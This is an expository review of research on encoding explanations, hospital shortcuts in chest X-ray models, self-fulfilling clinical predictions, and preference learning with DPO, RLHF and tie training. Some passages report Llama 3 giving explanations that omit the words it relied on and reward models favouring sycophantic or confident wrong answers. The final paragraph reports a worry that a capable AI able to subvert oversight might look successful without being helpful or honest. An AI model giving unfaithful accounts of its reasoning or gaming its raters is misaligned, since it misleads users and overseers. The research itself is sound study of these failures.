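The paper's main test case has the same structure as the troponin example. Suppose half of the patients have abnormal troponin. For them, the heart scan agrees with the outcome 90% of the time and the chest X-ray is irrelevant. For the other half, the X-ray agrees 90% of the time and the heart scan is irrelevant. Among all patients with a bad heart scan, 70% die (90% of those with abnormal troponin and 50% of the rest). But if a method shows the heart scan only when troponin is abnormal, anyone who knows this and sees a bad scan can put the risk at 90%. The extra 20 points come from the choice of image, so the explanation is encoding. Showing the troponin as well would fix this.

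Two existing scores, ROAR and FRESH, rate an explanation by how badly the remaining inputs predict the label. They give the encoding explanation full marks, since without the relevant image the other inputs are useless. EVAL-X does better. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes. That guarantee fails if the explanation has to be short, as most people want it to be. Their new score, STRIPE-X, therefore takes the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty, α times the information that the choice of features adds about the label. In their experiments α was 20. For the troponin example, the formulas give these scores:

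| What the method shows | Encoding? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troponin and the relevant image | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| The relevant image only | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always the heart scan | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |

Guessing without any inputs scores −0.69, and an explanation that doesn't encode can't score lower than that if the estimates are accurate. A lower STRIPE-X score is therefore a sign of encoding, but a higher score doesn't rule it out. For any encoding explanation, a large enough α provably pushes its score below the scores of explanations that don't encode, but weak encoding may require an α much larger than 20. Raising α also magnifies any error in estimating the penalty.

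The new score also revealed a flaw in REAL-X, the group's earlier remedy. When REAL-X could show only one input, it produced the encoding explanation for at least 80% of simulated examples and for every example in a task built from pictures of cats and dogs. In 2021, when it could show more inputs, it had included the deciding feature.

The last experiment used Llama 3, a language model from 2024. Each review described a day and a movie with one adjective each, then ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The researchers asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the movie and for all the words it had based its answer on. Given "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow" with the plain ending, it selected only "hollow". With the instruction to reverse the adjectives, it selected only "resplendent". Its explanations left out the ending like this in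 more than 70% of cases, and they scored −2.78.

The omission is easy to see here because the ending determines which adjective counts. But this is one old model on one artificial template, and Puli and colleagues suggest that a better prompt or further training might help. Their definition also covers only explanations that select parts of the input. They leave open how to detect encoding in a rationale that a model writes in its own words, the more common kind of explanation from language models.

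### When a second hospital makes a model worse

In the NuRD experiment on chest X-rays, the researchers deliberately linked hospital to diagnosis. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that developers can create such a link by accident when they pool data.

They used four public collections of chest X-rays, each with 100,000 to 243,000 images, and nine labels, such as pneumonia or fluid in the lungs. For each label, they trained one model on a single hospital's data and another on the same data plus a second hospital's. They tested both models on data from both hospitals, so the added training data came from the hospital where the first model was likely to perform poorly. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups, the patients with and without the condition at each hospital.

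Adding images from the second hospital made the score worse in 47 of 108 settings, or 43%. When the researchers kept the total number of training images fixed, the share rose to 51%, so part of the benefit in the other settings came from having more images.

Compton and colleagues attribute the damage to differences in disease rates. Edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, appears in 26% of the images in CheXpert and 1.2% of those in PadChest. Within either collection, the hospital doesn't help predict edema. In the pooled data, however, an image from CheXpert is 21 times as likely to show edema as one from PadChest, so a model can gain accuracy by recognizing the hospital.

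A network can easily recognize which hospital an image came from. One could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy from an 8-by-8-pixel square at the centre of the image. Models trained only to predict disease also picked up this information. A simple classifier could use their internal representations to separate any two hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals that were not in the training data. Disease predictions from the same representations were only 70–80% accurate.

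To check whether the models relied on the hospital, the researchers split patients by whether a guess based on the hospital alone would be right. In 37 of the 47 bad cases, adding the second dataset raised accuracy for patients whom that guess would get right and lowered it for the others. A model that had learned to use the lungs better should not do worse on either group, so this is fairly strong evidence of a shortcut.

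A second cause may be that adding a hospital with little disease lowers the disease rate in the whole training set, which makes a model more likely to answer "healthy" at every hospital. The worst-group accuracies were very low to begin with, with a median of 16% for pneumonia, which suggests that the models were already missing most of the sick patients in some groups. Adding data tended to hurt more when the second hospital had a lower disease rate than the first, as expected under both explanations.

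#### Balancing the hospitals

An obvious remedy is to discard healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the two rates match. This improved on plain pooling in 45 of the 47 bad cases. The improvement doesn't settle which explanation is right, because discarding healthy patients also raises the overall disease rate. The balanced model beat the one trained on a single hospital in only 33 of those 45 cases, and in the other 12 the developers would have done better without the second dataset.

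Balancing helped most when the disease rates differed widely. In 26 of the 61 cases where pooling had already improved the model, balancing made it worse, probably because doing so discarded useful images. Balancing can also fail when features mix information about the hospital with information about the disease, which is the problem that NuRD's second step addresses.

Pooling helped in more than half of the settings, so the study doesn't show that pooling is usually a mistake. Zech and colleagues had earlier found that training on data from two hospitals improved average accuracy. That is consistent with the losses Compton and colleagues found, because an average can rise while one group does worse. Compton and colleagues kept the network and training procedure the same throughout, so a team that tuned its pooled model for the worst group might have avoided some of the losses.

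### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

A model can also cause harm without using any shortcut. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) consider a hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model to predict who will survive six months and gives the treatment only to those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

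To see what happens to the model's score, suppose a hospital used to give radiotherapy to all its patients, 100 with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. The model correctly predicts that, with treatment, 80% of the first group and 50% of the second will survive. The hospital now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the first group's survival, but only 30% of the second group survive without it.

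| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.75 |

AUC here is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. Twenty more people die, and the AUC rises because the two groups now differ more. A hospital monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

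A model that helps patients can also look worse once doctors use it. Suppose 30% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and doctors use a model to give a preventive drug to the high-risk group. If the drug halves that group's risk, the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. The hospital might then withdraw a model that was preventing heart attacks.

The paper proves when each outcome occurs in a simple setting with two kinds of patient, a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, and a mix of patients that stays the same. Knowing the old treatment policy, the change in AUC, and whether the predicted event is good or bad is then enough to tell whether a model did harm. The paper recommends this check only for models that hospitals have already deployed without proper testing. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, the AUC of harmful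 models sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

#### Calibration before and after

A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 50% chance of survival, about 50% survive. Hospitals check calibration less often than AUC. In the radiotherapy example, checking it would have revealed a problem, because the model still predicted 50% survival for a group in which only 30% now survived.

If the model had stayed calibrated, 50% of those patients would have survived without radiotherapy, the same as with it, so withholding it would have had no effect on survival. The paper's second theorem is that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then for each kind of patient either the treatment stayed the same or changing it made no difference. Perfect calibration after deployment is therefore a sign that a model meant to improve survival through better treatment decisions has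 failed to do so.

The theorem is weaker outside the simple setting. If patients with the same predicted risk respond differently to a treatment, benefits to some could offset equal harms to others, and the model would stay calibrated. Poor calibration is also ambiguous, because it appears whether patients do better or worse than predicted. In the radiotherapy example, updating the model on the new records would lower the prediction for fast-growing tumours to 30%, and those patients would still go without treatment.

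### How to validate a clinical model

In *Patterns*, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) recommend a cluster randomized trial as the best test. Researchers randomly choose which doctors or other caregivers get access to the model, then compare outcomes between the two groups' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is weaker, because other things may have changed in the meantime. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also advise developers who want to improve treatment to predict what would happen to a patient with and without it, which requires large trials or records that include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

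Ranganath's part in this paper was limited. According to its statement of contributions, van Amsterdam and Giovanni Cinà designed the study and wrote the first draft, and all the authors reviewed and edited it. He also co-wrote a broader statement of the same position with 19 other researchers. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, argues that developers should start from the patient outcome they want to improve and work backwards.

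One of their examples is a model that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test. Only an echocardiogram can confirm the disease, so developers can check the model only on patients who had both tests. Doctors had already chosen those patients for the more expensive test, so the results may not hold for everyone who has an electrocardiogram, the people a screening tool is meant to help.

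Randomized trials are expensive, so Joshi and colleagues propose two cheaper checks to run first. In a silent trial, the model runs in the background and doctors don't see its predictions. This can reveal that the patients or the images differ from the training data, as happened with a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. In off-policy evaluation, researchers use existing records to estimate what would have happened if doctors had followed the model.

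Neither check would have caught the radiotherapy problem. In a silent trial everyone would still have received treatment, so the predictions of 80% and 50% would have been correct. Off-policy evaluation needs records of similar patients who went untreated, and this hospital had none. The hospital would have needed a trial of radiotherapy, or evidence from elsewhere about who benefits from it.

Joshi and colleagues want hospitals to monitor patient outcomes as well as model performance after deployment. They also want TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for prediction models, to require developers to explain how the intended clinical use justifies their design and evaluation. Other specialists broadly agree. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* recommends that researchers compare AI-guided care with usual care, if necessary by using existing records to imitate a randomized trial.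 *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar danger with ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. If doctors withhold it from patients who a model predicts will die, fewer of them may survive, and nobody will notice if improvements in the machine could have saved them.

The replies closest to defending ordinary practice dispute how much of this problem is specific to AI and how many systems need a trial. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, the worry about self-fulfilling prophecies is legitimate, but developers can reduce the risk by giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. AI predictions might then be no more self-fulfilling than those of doctors, who also withdraw treatment from patients they expect to die. Giving those outcomes less weight would keep a model from learning from its own effects,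 but it would not have helped the first patients to lose radiotherapy, because the model in that case learned from records in which everyone received treatment.

The other reply, in *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models*, accepts that systems which determine diagnosis or treatment may need randomized trials, but suggests that tools to make clinicians more productive may not always need them. This is compatible with the argument about self-fulfilling prophecies, which applies only where a prediction changes a patient's care. The difficult cases are tools that affect care indirectly, such as one that summarizes a patient's notes and leaves out the word "denies".

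## Preference learning: rankings, win rate and spurious features, 2024 to 2026

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which doesn't teach it which answers people like. They then show raters two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model using the choices. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which Ranganath co-wrote, found that the resulting models often still give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. In *Preference learning made easy* (2025), Zhang and Ranganath argued that developers should look instead at the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers a model's own outputs to a competitor's.

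### RLHF and DPO

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores responses, to raters' comparisons of responses. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one response to another is σ(first score − second score). The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. The language model then writes responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A penalty of strength β keeps the language model close to the reference model, which is the model as it was before this training.

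Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi(l)} + c\right]\right), \qquad c = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}$$

Here π(w) is the probability the model gives w after the prompt, and π_ref(w) is the reference model's probability. When c is positive, the reference model gives the worse response a higher probability than the better one. If c is 10, that probability is e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as high.

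### Ranking accuracy

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which a model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other. The preference-trained models they tested generally scored below 60% across six datasets. The main exception was a synthetic dataset where most models scored above 90%, with or without preference training. On Alpaca Farm, a set of comparisons each rated by four people, the open model Zephyr-7B scored 54.5% before DPO and 54.3% after it.

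These figures are corrected for length. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so long responses tend to have very low probabilities, even though raters usually prefer the longer response. The correction uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead of their product. Without it, Zephyr scored 42% after DPO, worse than guessing.

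Perfect training wouldn't correct every pair either. If a share α of raters prefer w, the best possible result under either RLHF or DPO is

$$\frac{\pi^*(w)}{\pi^*(l)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1 and 75% of raters in agreement, the last factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. That reverses the ranking when c is 10, but not when c is 12, because the worse response then starts out 163,000 times as probable. Even so, by this formula a perfectly trained Zephyr would rank 98% of the Alpaca Farm pairs correctly (the median over five values of β), but the actual figure was 54%. Across four models, this "alignment gap" ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points.

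The ideal figures may be too high. They rest on the assumption that 99.9% of people would agree whenever all four raters did, but if the true share were 80%, four raters would still agree on the better response 41% of the time. The results without length correction are also hard to explain, because the lowest ideal accuracy for Zephyr is 90%. At β = 10, the largest value in the calculation, perfect training can at most double the ratio in favour of the preferred response, which could hardly raise a reference model from 42% to 90%. The low accuracies of the real models don't depend on the formula for the ideal figures.

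#### Why DPO leaves wrong rankings in place

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model, so the bracket in the loss is zero and the loss is 0.69 for every pair, however wrong its ranking is. The ranking becomes correct when π(w) reaches π(l), at which point the bracket equals c and the loss is −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, this loss is 0.31 when c is 10 and 0.007 when c is 50.

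Length alone can easily produce values like these. If each token has a probability of about 0.6, c starts at about 10 when the preferred response is 20 tokens longer and at about 50 when it is 100 tokens longer. Training also corrects a pair more weakly as its loss falls. When the loss reaches 0.007, the gradient with respect to the log-ratio is about 1% of its original size.

Chen and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on a dataset of comparisons from Anthropic. When Pythia's validation loss was lowest, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs it initially ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mostly because the model gave the preferred response a higher relative probability in pairs it already ranked correctly.

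The derivation applies to DPO at any scale, but the experiments used small models from 2024 or earlier, and the training runs used only one dataset. A stronger reference model might start with fewer serious errors. The authors also don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality.

#### When win rate falls

They then compared ranking accuracy with win rate as Pythia trained, using GPT-4 to judge 500 responses. Both rose at first, but then the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on test data was still improving, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting. In another experiment, they varied the reference model's influence and found that the two measures moved together when it was strong. They suspect that pushing the preferred and rejected responses too far apart damages the writing ability that a model gains from its original training.

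The paper's remarks on safety are the joint view of its seven authors, not a statement of Ranganath's personal views on AI risk or governance. The authors say it is hard to make a model follow even the preferences in its own training data. They warn that when language models judge other models or help improve themselves, poor rankings could create feedback loops that are hard to fix. But a model acting as a judge usually gives its verdict in words, and ranking accuracy doesn't measure the quality of those verdicts. The authors' more direct concern is that DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, which makes other, possibly undesirable, responses more likely.

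### Win rate as the only sound measure

Zhang and Ranganath object that ranking accuracy ignores how often a model would write each response. Suppose a model gives one short, bad answer 1% of the time and otherwise gives one of 9,900 good, long answers, each with a probability of 0.01%. It ranks the bad answer above every good one, so its ranking accuracy on those pairs is zero, even though 99% of its answers are good.

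They set two conditions for any score based on comparisons alone:

- **Preference-consistency:** With one prompt, one response from the model and one from a competitor, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's response.
- **Prevalence-consistency:** If a model gives response A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, its score must be 70% of A's score plus 30% of B's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of the competitor's responses.

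Any model is a mixture of single responses, so under these conditions the score must be the average of h(p), where p is the probability that the judge prefers the model's response and h is any increasing function. For ordinary win rate, h(p) = p.

The proof is short because the conditions already imply most of the conclusion. The averaging condition is the easier one to reject. It excludes every score that depends on the worst case, including worst-group accuracy, which Ranganath's group used to judge its own remedies for shortcuts. A developer might reasonably care more about the users a model serves worst than about the average user. A score that meets the conditions also can't reflect how bad a losing response is. A slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one get the same score if the judge always prefers the competitor's answer.

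The choice of h can also change which of two models scores higher. Suppose one model wins 60% of the time on every prompt, while another wins 90% of the time on half the prompts and 35% on the rest. The second has the higher ordinary win rate, 62.5%, but the first scores higher if h is the logarithm. But Zhang and Ranganath prove that if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, a model that gives only the highest-scoring responses is best for every h and against every competitor.

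#### A lower loss with worse answers

Their framework helps explain why the loss and the win rate diverged in 2024. Suppose a reference model gives answers A and B half the time each and almost never gives C. Raters always prefer A to B and would prefer either to C, but C isn't in the data. After training, the model gives A 40% of the time, B 4% and C 56%. Since A is now ten times as probable as B, the DPO loss with β = 0.1 falls from 0.69 to 0.58. But the win rate against the reference model, counting ties as half, falls from 50% to 31%.

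Collecting new comparisons of the model's own outputs during training would reveal the problem with C, but the loss still wouldn't be equivalent to win rate, because it measures how well the model predicts raters' choices. If 75% of raters prefer A to B, β is 1 and the reference model gives each half the time, the loss is lowest when the model gives A 75% of the time. Giving A 99% of the time would raise the win rate from 56% to 62%, but also the loss from 0.56 to 1.16. This increase in loss is partly intended, since β is meant to keep the model close to the reference model. In the example with C, however, the model moves away from the reference model and gets worse. The practical advice is to use win rate, not loss, to decide when to stop DPO.

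#### Why RLHF fell short

RLHF directly maximizes a form of win rate, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so in theory it should do better than DPO. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments with Pythia-2.8B, it did much worse than the theory predicted. Lowering the penalty's weight, β, should allow a higher win rate, but on a dataset of assistant conversations the win rate was 58% at β = 1, 67% at 0.1, 64% at 0.01 and 62% at 0.001. Errors in the reward model don't seem to be the reason, because the win rate at β = 0.1 fell from 67% to 54% when the researchers replaced the reward model with the judge that scored the final results.

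They blame optimization because runs that reached a lower training loss had higher win rates, while the choice of h, β or preference model made no consistent difference. The correlation is partly built in, since the training loss in RLHF is largely an estimate of win rate with the sign reversed. The tests also used only one small model and one training algorithm, so they don't show whether RLHF is inherently hard to optimize or these runs were poorly tuned.

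A simpler method is to fine-tune the model on the preferred responses and ignore the rejected ones. This is easy to optimize but can't raise the win rate as much. If a model gives A and B equally often and raters always prefer A, it will learn to give A 75% of the time, for a win rate of 62.5% against the original model. Always giving A would raise the win rate to 75%.

Zhang and Ranganath also show that RLHF with the usual penalty is a form of black box variational inference, Ranganath's method from 2014. The language model is the adjustable distribution q, and the target is the reference model's distribution, reweighted towards preferred responses. Because both methods estimate a gradient from random samples, Zhang and Ranganath suggest that techniques for reducing noise in variational inference could improve RLHF.

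### What comparisons can reveal

Preferences don't have to follow the Bradley–Terry model. Raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, and no set of scores can reproduce that. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that in such cases training finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the real preferences on average, with more weight on the pairs that appear most often. If all three pairs are equally common, A, B and C get the same score. If the data contain more comparisons of A with B, A scores higher than B. The ranking therefore depends on which comparisons the developers collected.

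Suitable scores always exist if the preferred and rejected responses come independently from two sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the strong model to its probability under the weak one. Developers can collect data this way, but any feature that distinguishes the strong model's writing, such as frequent bullet points, will count towards the score, whether or not it makes the answer better.

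### Spurious features in preference data

Length and bullet points can be spurious features in preference data, as grass can be in photographs of cows. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2025) describes how reward models use verbosity and an agreeable tone as shortcuts.

Removing one shortcut can introduce another. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. An older model favoured long answers to school maths problems. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected data to remove that preference, favoured short answers instead, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five also gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated plainly than when it admitted uncertainty. Removing a single direction from the models' internal representations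 reduced the length and uncertainty biases, but sycophancy was harder to remove.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, explain how DPO could learn such shortcuts even if raters ignored them. They analyse a simple model that takes a weighted sum of a response's features. At the first training step, each weight changes in proportion to the average difference in that feature between preferred and rejected responses. If accurate answers tend to be longer, the weight on length rises even when raters care only about accuracy.

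They also argue that some of this weight will generally remain, however much data of the same kind developers collect. The proof uses an approximation that holds only while the model is close to the reference model. The claim also doesn't hold if raters' choices follow Bradley–Terry and depend only on features that the model measures correctly. DPO then amounts to ordinary logistic regression and, with enough data and training, would add no weight to length. The argument is more convincing when the model can't measure quality well. A model that can't distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones may predict raters' choices better by using a proof's length, just as grass helps a classifier with a blurred photograph.

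#### Training on ties

The proposed remedy is tie training, which adds pairs of equally good responses and chooses the "winner" at random. Suppose the number inside σ in the DPO loss is 2 for such a pair because one response is longer. The loss is 0.13 if the longer response wins and 2.13 if it loses, an average of 1.13. If the model treated the two responses alike, the number would be 0 and the loss 0.69. Training therefore moves the number toward 0, and because the responses are equally good, this makes the model rely less on length.

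Moya and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, which had to choose the better of two hotels. The right choice depended on features such as price, distance and rating, but irrelevant details, such as lobby size, matched it almost perfectly in training. The table also includes a comparison from the researchers' post about the paper, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*. That comparison used ties in which the two hotels differed little in the irrelevant details.

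| Training data | Same correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ sharply | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so extra data alone can't explain why the sharply differing ties did better when the correlation was reversed. In a separate test on a small neural network, accuracy with the correlation reversed stayed at about 25% when the number of ordinary comparisons increased from 2,000 to 128,000.

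*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, makes the method more efficient by selecting the ties that a DPO-trained model treats most unequally, since the model has little to learn from ties it already treats as ties. In a similar hotel task with the correlation reversed, accuracy was 92% with 500 selected ties and 75% with 500 random ones. In another task, the safer of two responses was always the right choice but usually contained more emojis during training. Accuracy on that task was 68% with selected ties and 59% with random ones.

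Both studies used a small language model and spurious features that the researchers had planted. Neither shows that the method works on natural preference data. NuRD requires someone to identify the nuisance. Tie training can work without this as long as the tied responses happen to differ in the spurious feature, but someone has to recognize that two responses are equally good, which may be difficult for long or technical answers.

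*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) proposes an alternative to random labels when the spurious feature is style. It makes the response in the less favoured style win every tie, and weights the ties so that winners have no style advantage on average at the start of training. This cancels a bias that random labels leave in place, but it requires an assumption that random labels don't.

The main worry in the researchers' post is that a model could learn to value looking successful instead of being helpful and honest. The two usually go together in training, but a more capable system that can subvert oversight could look successful without being helpful and honest. A commenter pointed out that raters often reward what looks good after a quick check, so the labels may be wrong. More careful raters could identify better ties, but they make mistakes too. The reply accepted that tie training can't go beyond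 the best judgement available, though it could still make a model rely less on what looks good at a glance.
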